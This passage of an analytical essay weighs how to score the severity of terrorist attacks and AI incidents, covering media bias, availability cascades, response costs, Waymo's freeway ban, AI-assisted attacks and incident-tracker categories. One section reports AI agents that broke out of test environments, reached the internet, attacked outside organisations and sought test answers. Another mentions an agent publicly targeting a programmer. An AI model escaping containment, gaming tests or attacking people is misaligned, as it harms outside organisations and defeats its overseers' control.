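Except for support for retaliation, the effects that people can measure quickly have a weaker or less certain relationship with deaths. An early survey or a count of hospital visits therefore adds information that the death toll doesn't contain, whereas an early estimate of lasting illness would have to rely on the death toll or the number of people exposed.

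Surveys in the first few weeks after an attack can't diagnose PTSD, which requires symptoms that last for more than a month. A survey that starts after an attack also has no baseline unless somebody happened to ask the same questions beforehand. *Double Shield*, for example, reports that the rate of probable PTSD in Israel almost doubled between a national survey a few weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and a repeat six weeks after it. But war, missile attacks and the evacuation of 150,000 people had begun by the second survey, so the increase can't all be due to the attack.

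Measured distress can depend as much on when people are surveyed as on the attack itself. In a national survey in the first week after 11 September, 44 percent of American adults reported substantial stress. Two months later, only 16 percent had symptoms that had persisted since that week. An incident surveyed early would therefore look much worse than an equally distressing one surveyed in its third month. A database that records distress should give the date of each survey beside the result, and incidents should be compared only at similar intervals after they occur.

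## Whether scoring public reaction rewards publicity and prejudice

Even a well-timed survey of public reaction may be a poor measure of the harm an attack did. How strongly people react depends partly on press coverage, who the attacker and victims are, and what officials say, none of which changes what happened to the victims. A score based on public reaction could therefore rate one attack above another only because it got more coverage, or because the attacker belonged to an unpopular minority. If governments used such scores to set priorities, they would favour harms that already had the public's attention, and attackers would have another reason to seek publicity.

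This objection is strongest against scores that count headlines or expressions of concern instead of measuring harm. It is weaker against measures of distress, because distress that coverage causes is real harm, and an accurate measure should include it.

### Who and what gets covered

Casualties explain little of the coverage that terrorist attacks receive. *More Bang for the Buck* (Jetter, 2019) examined New York Times coverage of 60,341 days with terrorist attacks in 189 countries between 1970 and 2012. A suicide attack produced an additional 0.6 articles, as much as the estimated effect of 95 casualties. If that effect is proportional, about 158 casualties produce one more article. The greater deadliness of suicide attacks does not seem to explain their extra coverage, according to *Terrorism and the Media* (Jetter, 2014).

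The public may not share the newspapers' interest in suicide attacks. Jetter found that suicide attacks had only a weak link with Google searches and none with coverage on C-SPAN, a channel that broadcasts political discussions directly. A count of articles is therefore a poor measure even of public attention.

The attacker's religion makes a large difference in the United States. Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019), in *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, collected 3,541 articles about 136 American attacks between 2006 and 2015. Muslims committed 17 of the attacks, which received 50.4 percent of the coverage. The average attack by a Muslim therefore received about seven times as much coverage as the average of the other 119:

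(50.4 ÷ 17) ÷ (49.6 ÷ 119) ≈ 7.1

Some of this gap has other causes. Attacks received more coverage if they killed more people, targeted the government or police, or led to an arrest, which gave reporters a trial to follow. After adjusting for these differences, Kearns and colleagues estimate that attacks by Muslims received 357 percent more coverage, or about 4.6 times as much. Each additional death raised coverage by 46 percent, so having a Muslim attacker raised coverage about as much as four additional deaths.

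The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 attacks by Muslims, and its margin of error runs from about two to ten times as much coverage. The two most famous cases, the Boston Marathon bombing and the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base, accounted for about a quarter of all the coverage, but the gap was slightly larger without them. Links to a larger organisation didn't explain the gap either. Editors may have been prejudiced, or they may have expected their readers to care more about attacks by Muslims.

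The evidence that the victims' identity affects coverage is weaker. Attacks on Muslims and other minorities seemed to receive less coverage, but the differences could be due to chance.

### What people call terrorism

The description of an attack also affects how people classify it. Huff and Kertzer (2017) showed 1,400 Americans summaries of violent incidents with randomly varied details and asked whether each was terrorism. They used the answers to predict how people would classify an incident like the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, depending on how it was described.

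| Description of the attacker | Predicted chance that people call it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Motivated by policy goals | 66% |
| Motivated by policy goals, and Muslim | 73% |

The number of dead is the same in every row. A political motive is part of most definitions of terrorism, so the rise from 48 to 66 percent is reasonable. The further rise to 73 percent is harder to defend, because only the attacker's religion has changed. This second rise is also much smaller than the gap in news coverage, so the public may be less biased than the coverage suggests. However, people who call a shooting terrorism are classifying it, and somebody can be just as frightened by a shooting they call a crime.

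Officials influence these judgements too. In 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston and told investigators that he wanted to start a race war. The FBI director still said that, from what he knew so far, he didn't see the murders as a political act. Officials can also raise concern when there has been no attack. Mueller and Stewart report in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* that the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem jumped around the time of official warnings before the 2004 election.

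### How concern feeds on itself

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit can make public concern grow without new evidence. Each person who expresses a worry makes the danger easier for others to imagine, and some of them then express the same worry. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists, companies and politicians can start one deliberately.

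The process is partly informational, because people who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe. Even sensible people can go wrong this way. Suppose a waste site is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident has private evidence that is correct 70 percent of the time. They speak in turn, and the first two say the site is dangerous. The third has evidence that it is safe, but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so the third also says it is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to everyone who speaks afterwards. If the site is safe, there is a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case a thousand residents could report a danger based on the evidence of two.

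The other part is reputational, since people may say they are worried because they expect disapproval if they don't. This difference matters for a severity score because somebody frightened by a false rumour is still suffering, while somebody who only claims to be afraid is not. Public statements don't show who is actually afraid, although a confidential survey might.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers reported that nearby residents feared for their health. One resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests, and in 1978 the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril". The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 a leaked study found chromosome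 abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed a law providing $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites.

Scientists later discredited the chromosome study. Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up research found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and they consider it unproven that the waste ever posed a significant risk, though this doesn't show that the site was safe. If they are right, a score based on public reaction would have ranked Love Canal among the worst environmental disasters in American history, while a count of illnesses caused by the chemicals might have been close to zero. Neither number would be a good summary, since more than 900 families had to move and many people were terrified.

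A concern that spreads through a cascade can still be valid. Kuran and Sunstein list the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and say that such campaigns often draw attention to problems people have neglected for years.

Strong emotions can distort people's reactions even without a cascade. Sunstein uses "probability neglect" to mean the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. *Public perception of terrorism attacks*, an experiment in two countries, found that participants focused on the severity of attacks and gave too little weight to their probability.

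In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), Sunstein concludes that policy should follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements of risk. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that these judgements also express cultural values, which democratic procedures should respect. Their disagreement is mainly about which risks a society should accept. An analyst can rate harm that has already happened without taking a side, but has to take one when deciding which kinds of harm the scale should include.

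### Who is responsible for the cost of the response

Much of the cost of an attack can come from how people and governments respond. Mueller and Stewart give these estimates in millions of 2017 dollars, valuing each life at about $7.5 million.

| Attack | Approximate total | Indirect and social costs | Lives and property | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2005 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 52 |
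| Manchester, 2017 | 2,500 | 2,300 | 200 | 23 |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 500 | 100 to 500 | 35 | 3 |
| Orlando, 2016 | 425 | 50 | 375 | 49 |
| Fort Hood, 2009 | 115 | 15 | 100 | 13 |

The Boston bombing has a higher total cost than the Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 16 times as many people. The difference comes from the cost of policing and of shutting down the city. At the low end of the range for those costs, Boston's total would be only $135 million. The Manchester figure is even less reliable, because it is based on the assumption that indirect losses were half of London's. Mueller and Stewart themselves think many of the indirect costs are too high.

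They argue that people change their behaviour less than they say they do. Since 2002, about a quarter of Americans have told pollsters that the attacks of 11 September permanently changed how they live. Yet Americans took 354 million domestic overnight leisure trips in 2002, up from 337 million in 2000. Air travel, however, took more than three years to recover. National totals also can't show how many trips people would have taken without the attacks, or whether a frightened minority stayed at home.

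Mueller and Stewart also argue that public fear doesn't force governments to overreact. In 1988 a bomb on an airliner over Lockerbie killed 187 Americans, and the US government responded mainly with police work, which voters accepted. Support for invading Iraq rose after 11 September but fell back to about its earlier level within months, well before the invasion. On this view, a severity score for the 11 September attacks that included the cost of the Iraq war would measure a president's decision.

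Former officials Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer reply that terrorism demands attention as long as people's reactions to it disrupt domestic politics and foreign policy. They may be right about politics, but a Boston shop that lost a day's trade when the police closed the city lost the same amount whether or not the closure was necessary. It is harder to decide how much of that loss to attribute to the bombers. Attributing all of it to them would make an attack look more severe the worse officials handled it.

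In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives a reason to take fear seriously even when it is out of proportion. About 1,000 people in Britain estimated annual passenger deaths in railway accidents at 99 on average, excluding outliers, when the true figure was about six. Experts could call it irrational to spend close to £100 million for each life saved by a new train-protection system, when British regulators normally valued a life at about £1 million. But Wolff points out that this judgment assumes that preventing deaths is the only aim. If reducing fear is also a legitimate aim, and public information rarely reduces it, expensive safety equipment might be worth buying for reassurance.

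Whether security equipment is worth buying to calm public fear depends on whether it reassures anyone. Mueller and Stewart note that the United States spent well over an extra $1 trillion on domestic security after 2001, and many Americans still felt no safer from terrorism than before. This is a good argument against the spending, but the fear is still unpleasant. Regulators already put a price on minor complaints such as headaches, and they could price a day of fear in the same way, whether or not the fear was reasonable. Doing so might encourage campaigners to spread fear, which is a reason to be careful about how officials use the figure.

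A disruptive response to an accident can also do harm when people aren't very afraid. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in England and killed four people, the rail industry imposed speed limits across the network. Trains became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, and one estimate puts the extra road deaths in the first month at up to five. Wolff thinks the passengers behaved quite rationally, given the state of the trains. The extra driving would therefore be a poor measure of fear.

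### Whether a high score rewards attackers

If terrorists want attention, a high score for public reaction might look like a sign of success. Nacos (2003) argues in *The Terrorist Calculus behind 9-11* that the attacks of 11 September were very successful as publicity but didn't provoke the great clash between Muslims and their enemies that al-Qaeda wanted. Nacos thought that success could still make the attacks a model for others. Jetter found in 2014 that more media attention predicts more attacks, other things being equal. This doesn't prove that coverage causes attacks, since a group beginning a long campaign may attract reporters and also be likely to strike again.

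Attackers gain much less from a severity score than from news coverage. After a week on television, they probably gain little from a database entry months later, although a government could make scores more valuable to them by announcing the scores at press conferences. Casualty scores can also encourage attackers, and the incentive is worse, because a group that wants to top a ranking based on deaths has to kill more people rather than frighten more.

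Mueller and Stewart recommend treating terrorists more like common criminals, to give them less glory. A database could partly do this by leaving out attackers' names. It should probably still record their religion and politics where known, because otherwise nobody could check whether attacks by one group consistently received higher scores.

### Harms that nobody reacts to

The opposite bias, missing incidents that get little coverage, may be more serious. More than a quarter of the attacks that Kearns and colleagues studied received no coverage in the sources they searched. Jetter looked at attacks worldwide and found that those in more distant countries received less attention. People in those places may be just as frightened, but a measure based on American headlines would record almost none of their fear. AI incident databases have a similar weakness because they rely heavily on news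 reports.

Familiar harms can also go unnoticed in rich countries. When Wolff was writing, about 3,500 people a year died on British roads, and railway deaths had probably not exceeded road deaths in any week for 50 years. Train crashes still caused far more public concern. In 2011, 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs. About half of such victims are babies and small children, whose parents may grieve for the rest of their lives. Their grief is a severe psychological effect, but it is private and leads to few headlines or laws.

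A score for public reaction would miss that grief almost entirely. A count of deaths would at least include the children. But both measures would rate the harm at close to zero when the injuries are psychological and the press ignores the people who suffer them.

### Possible safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to measure illness and changed behaviour instead of headlines. The score then depends on what happened to people, and it can include harm that no newspaper reported. Coverage can still influence the score because it may have caused some of the illness, and behaviour can change for reasons other than fear, as it did after Hatfield. Surveys are also expensive, especially for small groups. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about ten people from a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population. To find out how an incident affected that minority, researchers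 would have to deliberately recruit many more of its members, which requires knowing in advance who might have suffered.

Waiting before scoring gives investigators time to correct early mistakes. Huff and Kertzer note that facts about an attacker's motives may take days or weeks to emerge, and the scientific claims about Love Canal took years to check. But a late score is of little use to a regulator who must act now, and early distress may fade before anyone asks about it. Researchers could collect data early and publish the score later, perhaps with a provisional rating in the meantime. Even then, waiting won't necessarily undo a cascade. For example, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem in 1987.

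Analysts could also rate harm and reaction separately. The harm rating would cover deaths, illness and losses to the people affected, and the reaction rating would cover media coverage, public concern and new laws. Readers could then see when an incident had received far more or less attention than its known harm would suggest. Some effects would be hard to classify. An evacuation, for example, is a response by officials, but people who lose their homes because of it are harmed. Analysts would need a rule for these cases, such as counting the families' losses as harm while recording that an official order caused them. Two ratings would take more work than a single score, and some users would probably add them together anyway.

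Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, with peer review and a public database of scientific information about risks. A similar arrangement could let independent reviewers set severity scores without having to satisfy the press or a minister. But they might also dismiss justified complaints, particularly from people with little influence. A right to request a new review when new evidence appears would reduce that risk, though someone would still have to pay to gather the evidence.

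## Which parts of the terrorism argument apply to AI incidents

Terrorists choose their targets and timing partly to affect the people watching, whereas most AI incidents, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a pedestrian, aren't meant to frighten anyone. Only part of the terrorism argument for measuring public effects depends on motive, so the rest may apply to these incidents too. Applying any of it to AI is still an inference.

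The claim that severity includes all the harm an event causes, whoever suffers it, applies fully to AI incidents, because depression is just as bad after a software fault as after a bombing.

The claim that public effects often far exceed the harm to direct victims is less certain for AI. Terrorists who want attention choose methods likely to attract it, such as hijacking, so their attacks probably have unusually large public effects relative to their casualties. Nobody chooses AI accidents for the attention they will attract. Some accidents still have very large public effects, as Three Mile Island did, but the ratios found for terrorism may not hold for AI accidents.

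One objection to scoring public reaction is that a high score might please a terrorist. This objection is weaker for software faults, which have no motive behind them. Another objection, that press coverage is uneven, applies to accidents as much as to attacks.

### Misuse aimed at an audience

The argument from intention applies when somebody uses AI to influence or frighten people. It may be even stronger for influence campaigns than for terrorism. A bombing has direct victims as well as an audience, but an influence campaign may have only an audience, so a measure that ignores the audience leaves out the effect the campaign was meant to have. Intimidation is similar. Someone who sends a witness a fake recording of their child screaming does harm by frightening the witness.

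Some deliberate misuse is not aimed at an audience. A criminal who clones a voice to trick a bank would prefer that nobody noticed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI to help terrorists raise money mainly through fraud and deception, which presumably also work best in secret. A database should therefore record both whether someone acted on purpose and whether they wanted to affect people beyond the direct victims.

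An intended effect counts as harm only if it happens. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails, and that AI makes it cheaper to produce without guaranteeing that it persuades anyone. An ambitious campaign that changed no minds should get a low severity rating. Knowing the campaign's purpose still helps researchers decide whose beliefs or behaviour to measure.

### Waymo's cars on California freeways

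Signal value doesn't depend on intention, because an accident can also reveal future danger. On 11 November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

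California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department was judging what might happen next, because construction zones contain workers and equipment. The incidents would score zero on a scale that counts only actual casualties.

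Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company says its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

These figures don't show that the ban was a mistake. An average over all driving can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation, and Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in California for only a year. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven using different technology from what is now on the road.

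The incidents were more informative because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. A department spokesperson says in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that they followed restrictions and corrective action after similar incidents on 18 May. Suppose officials had thought there was an 80 percent chance that the corrections had worked. Suppose also that the chance of another incursion by November was 5 percent if they had worked and 60 percent if they hadn't. After another incursion, the probability that they had worked would be

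(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 25 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a failed repair can justify a strong response even if nobody is hurt.

Software faults can also have more signal value than human mistakes. A fleet of cars may all run the same software, so an error by one car is stronger evidence about the rest than one driver's error is about other drivers. But an update can remove a fault from the whole fleet, so the signal may go out of date sooner.

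Publicity may also have influenced the response. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists a viral clip of the car trying to pass the police among the events before the ban. The department's stated reason was the repeated entries into construction zones, which would have been just as dangerous without a video. But if the clip made officials act sooner, the response depended partly on whether someone happened to be filming.

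### AI agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. News reports of these incidents mention no injuries.

The breaches fall somewhere between accidents and attacks. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but there is no sign that they were trying to influence the public. The argument from intention therefore doesn't apply, and in this respect the breaches are more like accidents.

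According to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the AI Act.

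Some of the Commission's questions concern harm already done, such as whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Others concern future danger. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

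The outcome may depend on a legal question unrelated to severity. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers model testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this question. If the lawyers are right, the companies may never be fined, but the breaches will have been just as harmful and revealing. A severity score that rose with the official response would depend on how the exemption is interpreted.

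### Why signal value needs its own field

If Waymo's engineers had discovered the same fault on a closed track, they would have learned much of what the freeway incidents revealed without putting any construction workers at risk. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the barrier stops it, the company likewise learns something important about the model without harming outsiders. Counting signal value toward severity would make such discoveries look like disasters and could discourage companies from disclosing them.

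Leaving signal value out of the record would also be a mistake, because a regulator who sorted incidents by casualties would find the Waymo incursions at the bottom of the list, next to trivial faults. Recording signal value in a separate field avoids this problem. The table shows how this might work for three events.

| Event | Known harm | What it revealed | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
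| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | One death | The system could fail to recognise a pedestrian, and an inattentive operator was no safeguard | Federal investigators recommended stricter oversight of testing |
| Waymo freeway incursions, 2026 | No injuries or collisions | Corrections made after May had not solved the problem | California barred driverless freeway operations |
| Test-environment breaches, 2026 | Agents breached four organisations, with no reported injuries | The companies' containment could fail | The EU requested information and was preparing investigations |

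Signal value and severity also change for different reasons. A severity rating should change only if investigators learn more about the harm or if further harm appears. Signal value can fall once engineers fix the fault, or rise if somebody finds the same fault in other systems. A signal rating therefore needs a date and a short explanation. It will always be more speculative than a count of injuries, which is another reason to keep it separate from the severity rating.

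Signal value can still be a good reason to require a report, so an event can be urgent to report even if its severity is low. California's reporting rule for deceptive models already works somewhat like this, because it doesn't require any harm.

A response differs from the signal because it can cause real harm. If passengers switched from Waymo to human drivers, the rates in the independent study imply about 2.8 more crashes per million miles. This estimate is rough because the rates may not hold on freeways and some passengers could take a Waymo by ordinary streets instead. An assessment of the ban would weigh any extra crashes against the injuries it prevented.

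### The dispute over AI-assisted attacks

When a terrorist uses AI to plan an attack, the argument from intention clearly applies to the attack, but it is less clear how much the AI matters. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect the more likely danger of better attacks with guns and explosives. His examples include the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of somebody using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, and a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026.

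Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five people (the usual figure of three covers only the bombing itself), with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

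CSIS is more sceptical and endorses the view that claims about AI and terrorism often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Terrorists usually prefer cheap and reliable methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which a chatbot can't eliminate. CSIS predicts that AI will make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but says that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already dangerous.

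The two sides agree that incompetence prevents many attacks, but disagree mainly about how much of it better information would overcome. The Oklahoma City example supports Brobst's claim that information can make an attack deadlier. But the bombers got their information from military training, manuals and a novel, so the example also shows that determined attackers could manage without AI. The Paris attackers had support from ISIS, which a chatbot couldn't easily replace. A comparison of how often attackers succeed with and without AI would be better evidence, but neither side has one.

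Brobst also warns that AI-assisted attacks could cause "waves of fear and anti-tech backlash" far beyond the physical damage. He thinks the reaction to a major attack could include export controls, compulsory data collection and restrictions on distributing models. This is plausible, given how much disruption the anthrax letters caused while killing five people. But it is a forecast, and he gives no example of an AI-assisted attack that has had this effect.

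Such a backlash could happen even if CSIS is right that AI helps attackers only modestly. People might conclude from one attack that anybody with a chatbot can now build a bomb. Their fear would be a real effect of the attack but poor evidence of what AI had contributed.

### When AI made only a small contribution

The severity of an attack doesn't depend on how much AI helped. If a bomb kills 12 people, those deaths are equally bad whether the bomber learned to build it from a chatbot or a library book. But attributing all 12 deaths to AI in a database would exaggerate the harm AI causes. It is probably best to record the attack's full severity and estimate AI's contribution separately.

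In principle, the contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. Suppose a chatbot's advice raises the chance that a bomb works from 50 to 60 percent, and a working bomb kills 12 people either way. If the bomb works, the chance that it would have failed without the advice is

(0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 percent.

AI's expected contribution is then two of the 12 deaths. If the advice had raised the chance of success from 10 to 60 percent, AI's expected contribution would be ten. The calculation assumes that the advice never ruins a bomb that would otherwise have worked, although chatbots do give wrong answers.

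Nobody will know these probabilities for a real attack, so recording a rough category would be more honest than giving a percentage. The categories could be that the attacker merely consulted AI, used information from it, or probably couldn't have carried out the attack without it. The record should also include the evidence for the category chosen.

Even a rough category can be hard to assign when an attacker had several sources of help. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a device. If either source would have been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing. Judging them separately would therefore suggest that neither made a difference, even if the attack would have been impossible without at least one of them. Recording what the suspect used each source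 for would be more informative than dividing the deaths between them.

AI's share of the public effect can also differ from its share of the deaths. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024, a video showed a synthetic newsreader reporting on it. AI could have influenced how people reacted without helping anyone carry out the attack. CSIS warns that extremists may also use fabricated videos to exaggerate casualties, in which case people would react partly to deaths that never happened. An attack might also cause weeks of headlines about AI even though the attacker only asked a chatbot one useless question. A record needs separate judgements about AI's part in the casualties and its part in the reaction.

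Without those judgements, trends in AI harm will get harder to interpret as chatbots become ordinary tools. Suppose attacks kill 100 people every year, and the number killed by attackers who had consulted a chatbot rises from 5 to 50. A database that counted these deaths as AI harm would show a tenfold increase, even if the chatbots had made no difference to any attack.

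## Scoring AI incidents with few deaths and wide social effects

Existing severity scales work badly for AI harms that kill few people but affect a great many. Gomez and colleagues found this when they tested ten incidents against rules for deciding which ones need an international response. They rated Grok's sexualised images and a pattern of psychological crises among chatbot users at level 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither case reached level 4, "severe", in any category.

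### The stress test

The rules consist of eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident isn't in an excluded area, such as military use.
3. Some events escalate immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control.
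4. Incidents that share a root cause within a set period count as a group.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5.
6. Containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is necessary.

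| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate |
| Russian websites that seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
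| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a future school shooter | Discard |

An incident marked "discard" may still have involved serious harm. The framework discarded the case of the Israeli systems, which helped choose military targets, because it was military. It also discarded the case of the user whom OpenAI allegedly failed to report and who went on to carry out a school shooting, because AI might have given a warning but did not cause the attack.

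The results for Grok and the chatbots are harder to explain. Both cases escalated at the fifth criterion, which requires level 4, once Gomez and colleagues had grouped the individual images and conversations. They rated the images together at level 4 to 5. But they also report that neither case exceeded level 3 under the scale's written definitions. Most likely, they reached 3 by applying the definitions and a higher level by judging the whole pattern themselves. An official who applied the definitions literally might have stopped at 3.

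The scale had no level descriptions that fitted distress or loss of dignity. It also had no way to combine categories, so an incident that scored 3 in five of them still scored only 3 overall.

The test covers only ten incidents, which the framework's designers chose and rated themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. Two examples show that the scale has a gap, but a sample this small and selective can't show how many other incidents fall into it.

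### Whether the new categories close the gap

Gomez and colleagues almost certainly used the ten-category version of the MIT scale, because their framework reflects the law as of April 2026 and the June data that Giudici and colleagues analysed still had ten categories.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since added three categories that help with all three cases discussed below. Psychological harm covers the chatbot crises, epistemic harm covers influence campaigns, and child sexual exploitation and abuse covers the Grok images that showed minors. An adult woman's loss of dignity still has no category of its own, although some of its consequences would count as psychological harm.

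However, the tracker's taxonomy page doesn't define the levels of the new categories. If level 4 for psychological harm requires something like mass hospitalisation, the Grok images would probably still not reach it. The tracker would also miss harm spread over millions of conversations, since it rates incidents one at a time.

A low rating in the new categories will also be ambiguous, because the tracker uses "negligible" both for slight harm and for incidents with no reported harm of that type. A 1 for psychological harm could mean that the victims were fine or that no journalist asked how the incident had affected them.

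### The Grok images

Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, from research by the organisation AI Forensics. This is difficult to reconcile with the New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which works out at

1,800,000 ÷ (9 × 24) ≈ 8,300 images an hour.

Even if the peak rate of 6,700 images an hour had lasted all nine days, the total would be only 1.45 million, which is less than the higher figure. The two figures must therefore count different things, or at least one of them is wrong. The higher figure may include sexualised images of women that the other researchers did not class as non-consensual.

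The number of women shown in the images is missing, but it has little effect on the privacy rating because level 3 covers a wide range, from about 1,000 people to a million. If all 1.8 million images showed real women, there would be fewer than 1,000 women only if each appeared in more than 1,800 images on average, and more than a million only if each appeared in fewer than two. Level 3 is therefore a fairly safe rating, provided that a fake nude image counts as a breach of privacy.

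None of this measures distress. A woman who never learned that the image existed might suffer none, while one whose colleagues saw it might have to leave her job. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find the women and ask them, and some would learn of the image only by being asked.

### Chatbot users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users, or about 0.07 percent, had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. But Mengesha and colleagues report, from the same OpenAI update, that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A combined share can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the 0.07 percent probably covers only psychosis and mania. The 0.15 percent would be more than a million people a week, some of whom may also be in the psychosis and mania group.

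These figures measure how common the problems are among users, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused them. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and someone in a crisis at night may well turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. If chatbots caused or worsened 1 percent of the 500,000 cases, they harmed 5,000 people, and at 10 percent they harmed 50,000. OpenAI's estimate is compatible with either number or with zero. To estimate the share, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or compare heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

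Mengesha and colleagues come somewhat closer to showing causation by estimating how the chatbots replied when Americans sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

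The total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, even though better models nearly halved the risk in each conversation. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, the share of undesired responses fell from about 60 percent before August 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of the year.

The estimates depend on large assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every chatbot and to both years, so the threefold rise in conversations reflects only the growth in users. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots responded as well as ChatGPT, although character chatbots popular with teenagers may respond worse. When they allowed for these uncertainties, use grew while harm per conversation fell in 59 percent of their simulations. Both rose in 10 percent, and the trend was too uncertain to classify in the remaining 32 percent.

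A bad response does not necessarily injure the user. Many users will have ignored it, while a few may have died partly because of it. Gomez and colleagues mention reports of hospitalisations and deaths, and the two matching entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2024 were both suicides. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract any harm AI prevented, but they have no estimate of it.

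### Influence campaigns

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded and coordinated campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and synthetic media. The Doppelgänger network distributed this material by impersonating real news outlets. Another GRU-linked network, Pravda, used more than 280 websites to get Kremlin-friendly disinformation into AI training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated Pravda's narratives 33 percent of the time.

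This evidence shows that the GRU produced a lot of material and that some of it reached chatbots' answers. It doesn't show how many people read those answers, believed them, or voted differently as a result. The 33 percent figure may also overstate what ordinary users saw, since few people ask a chatbot about the stories an auditor would test.

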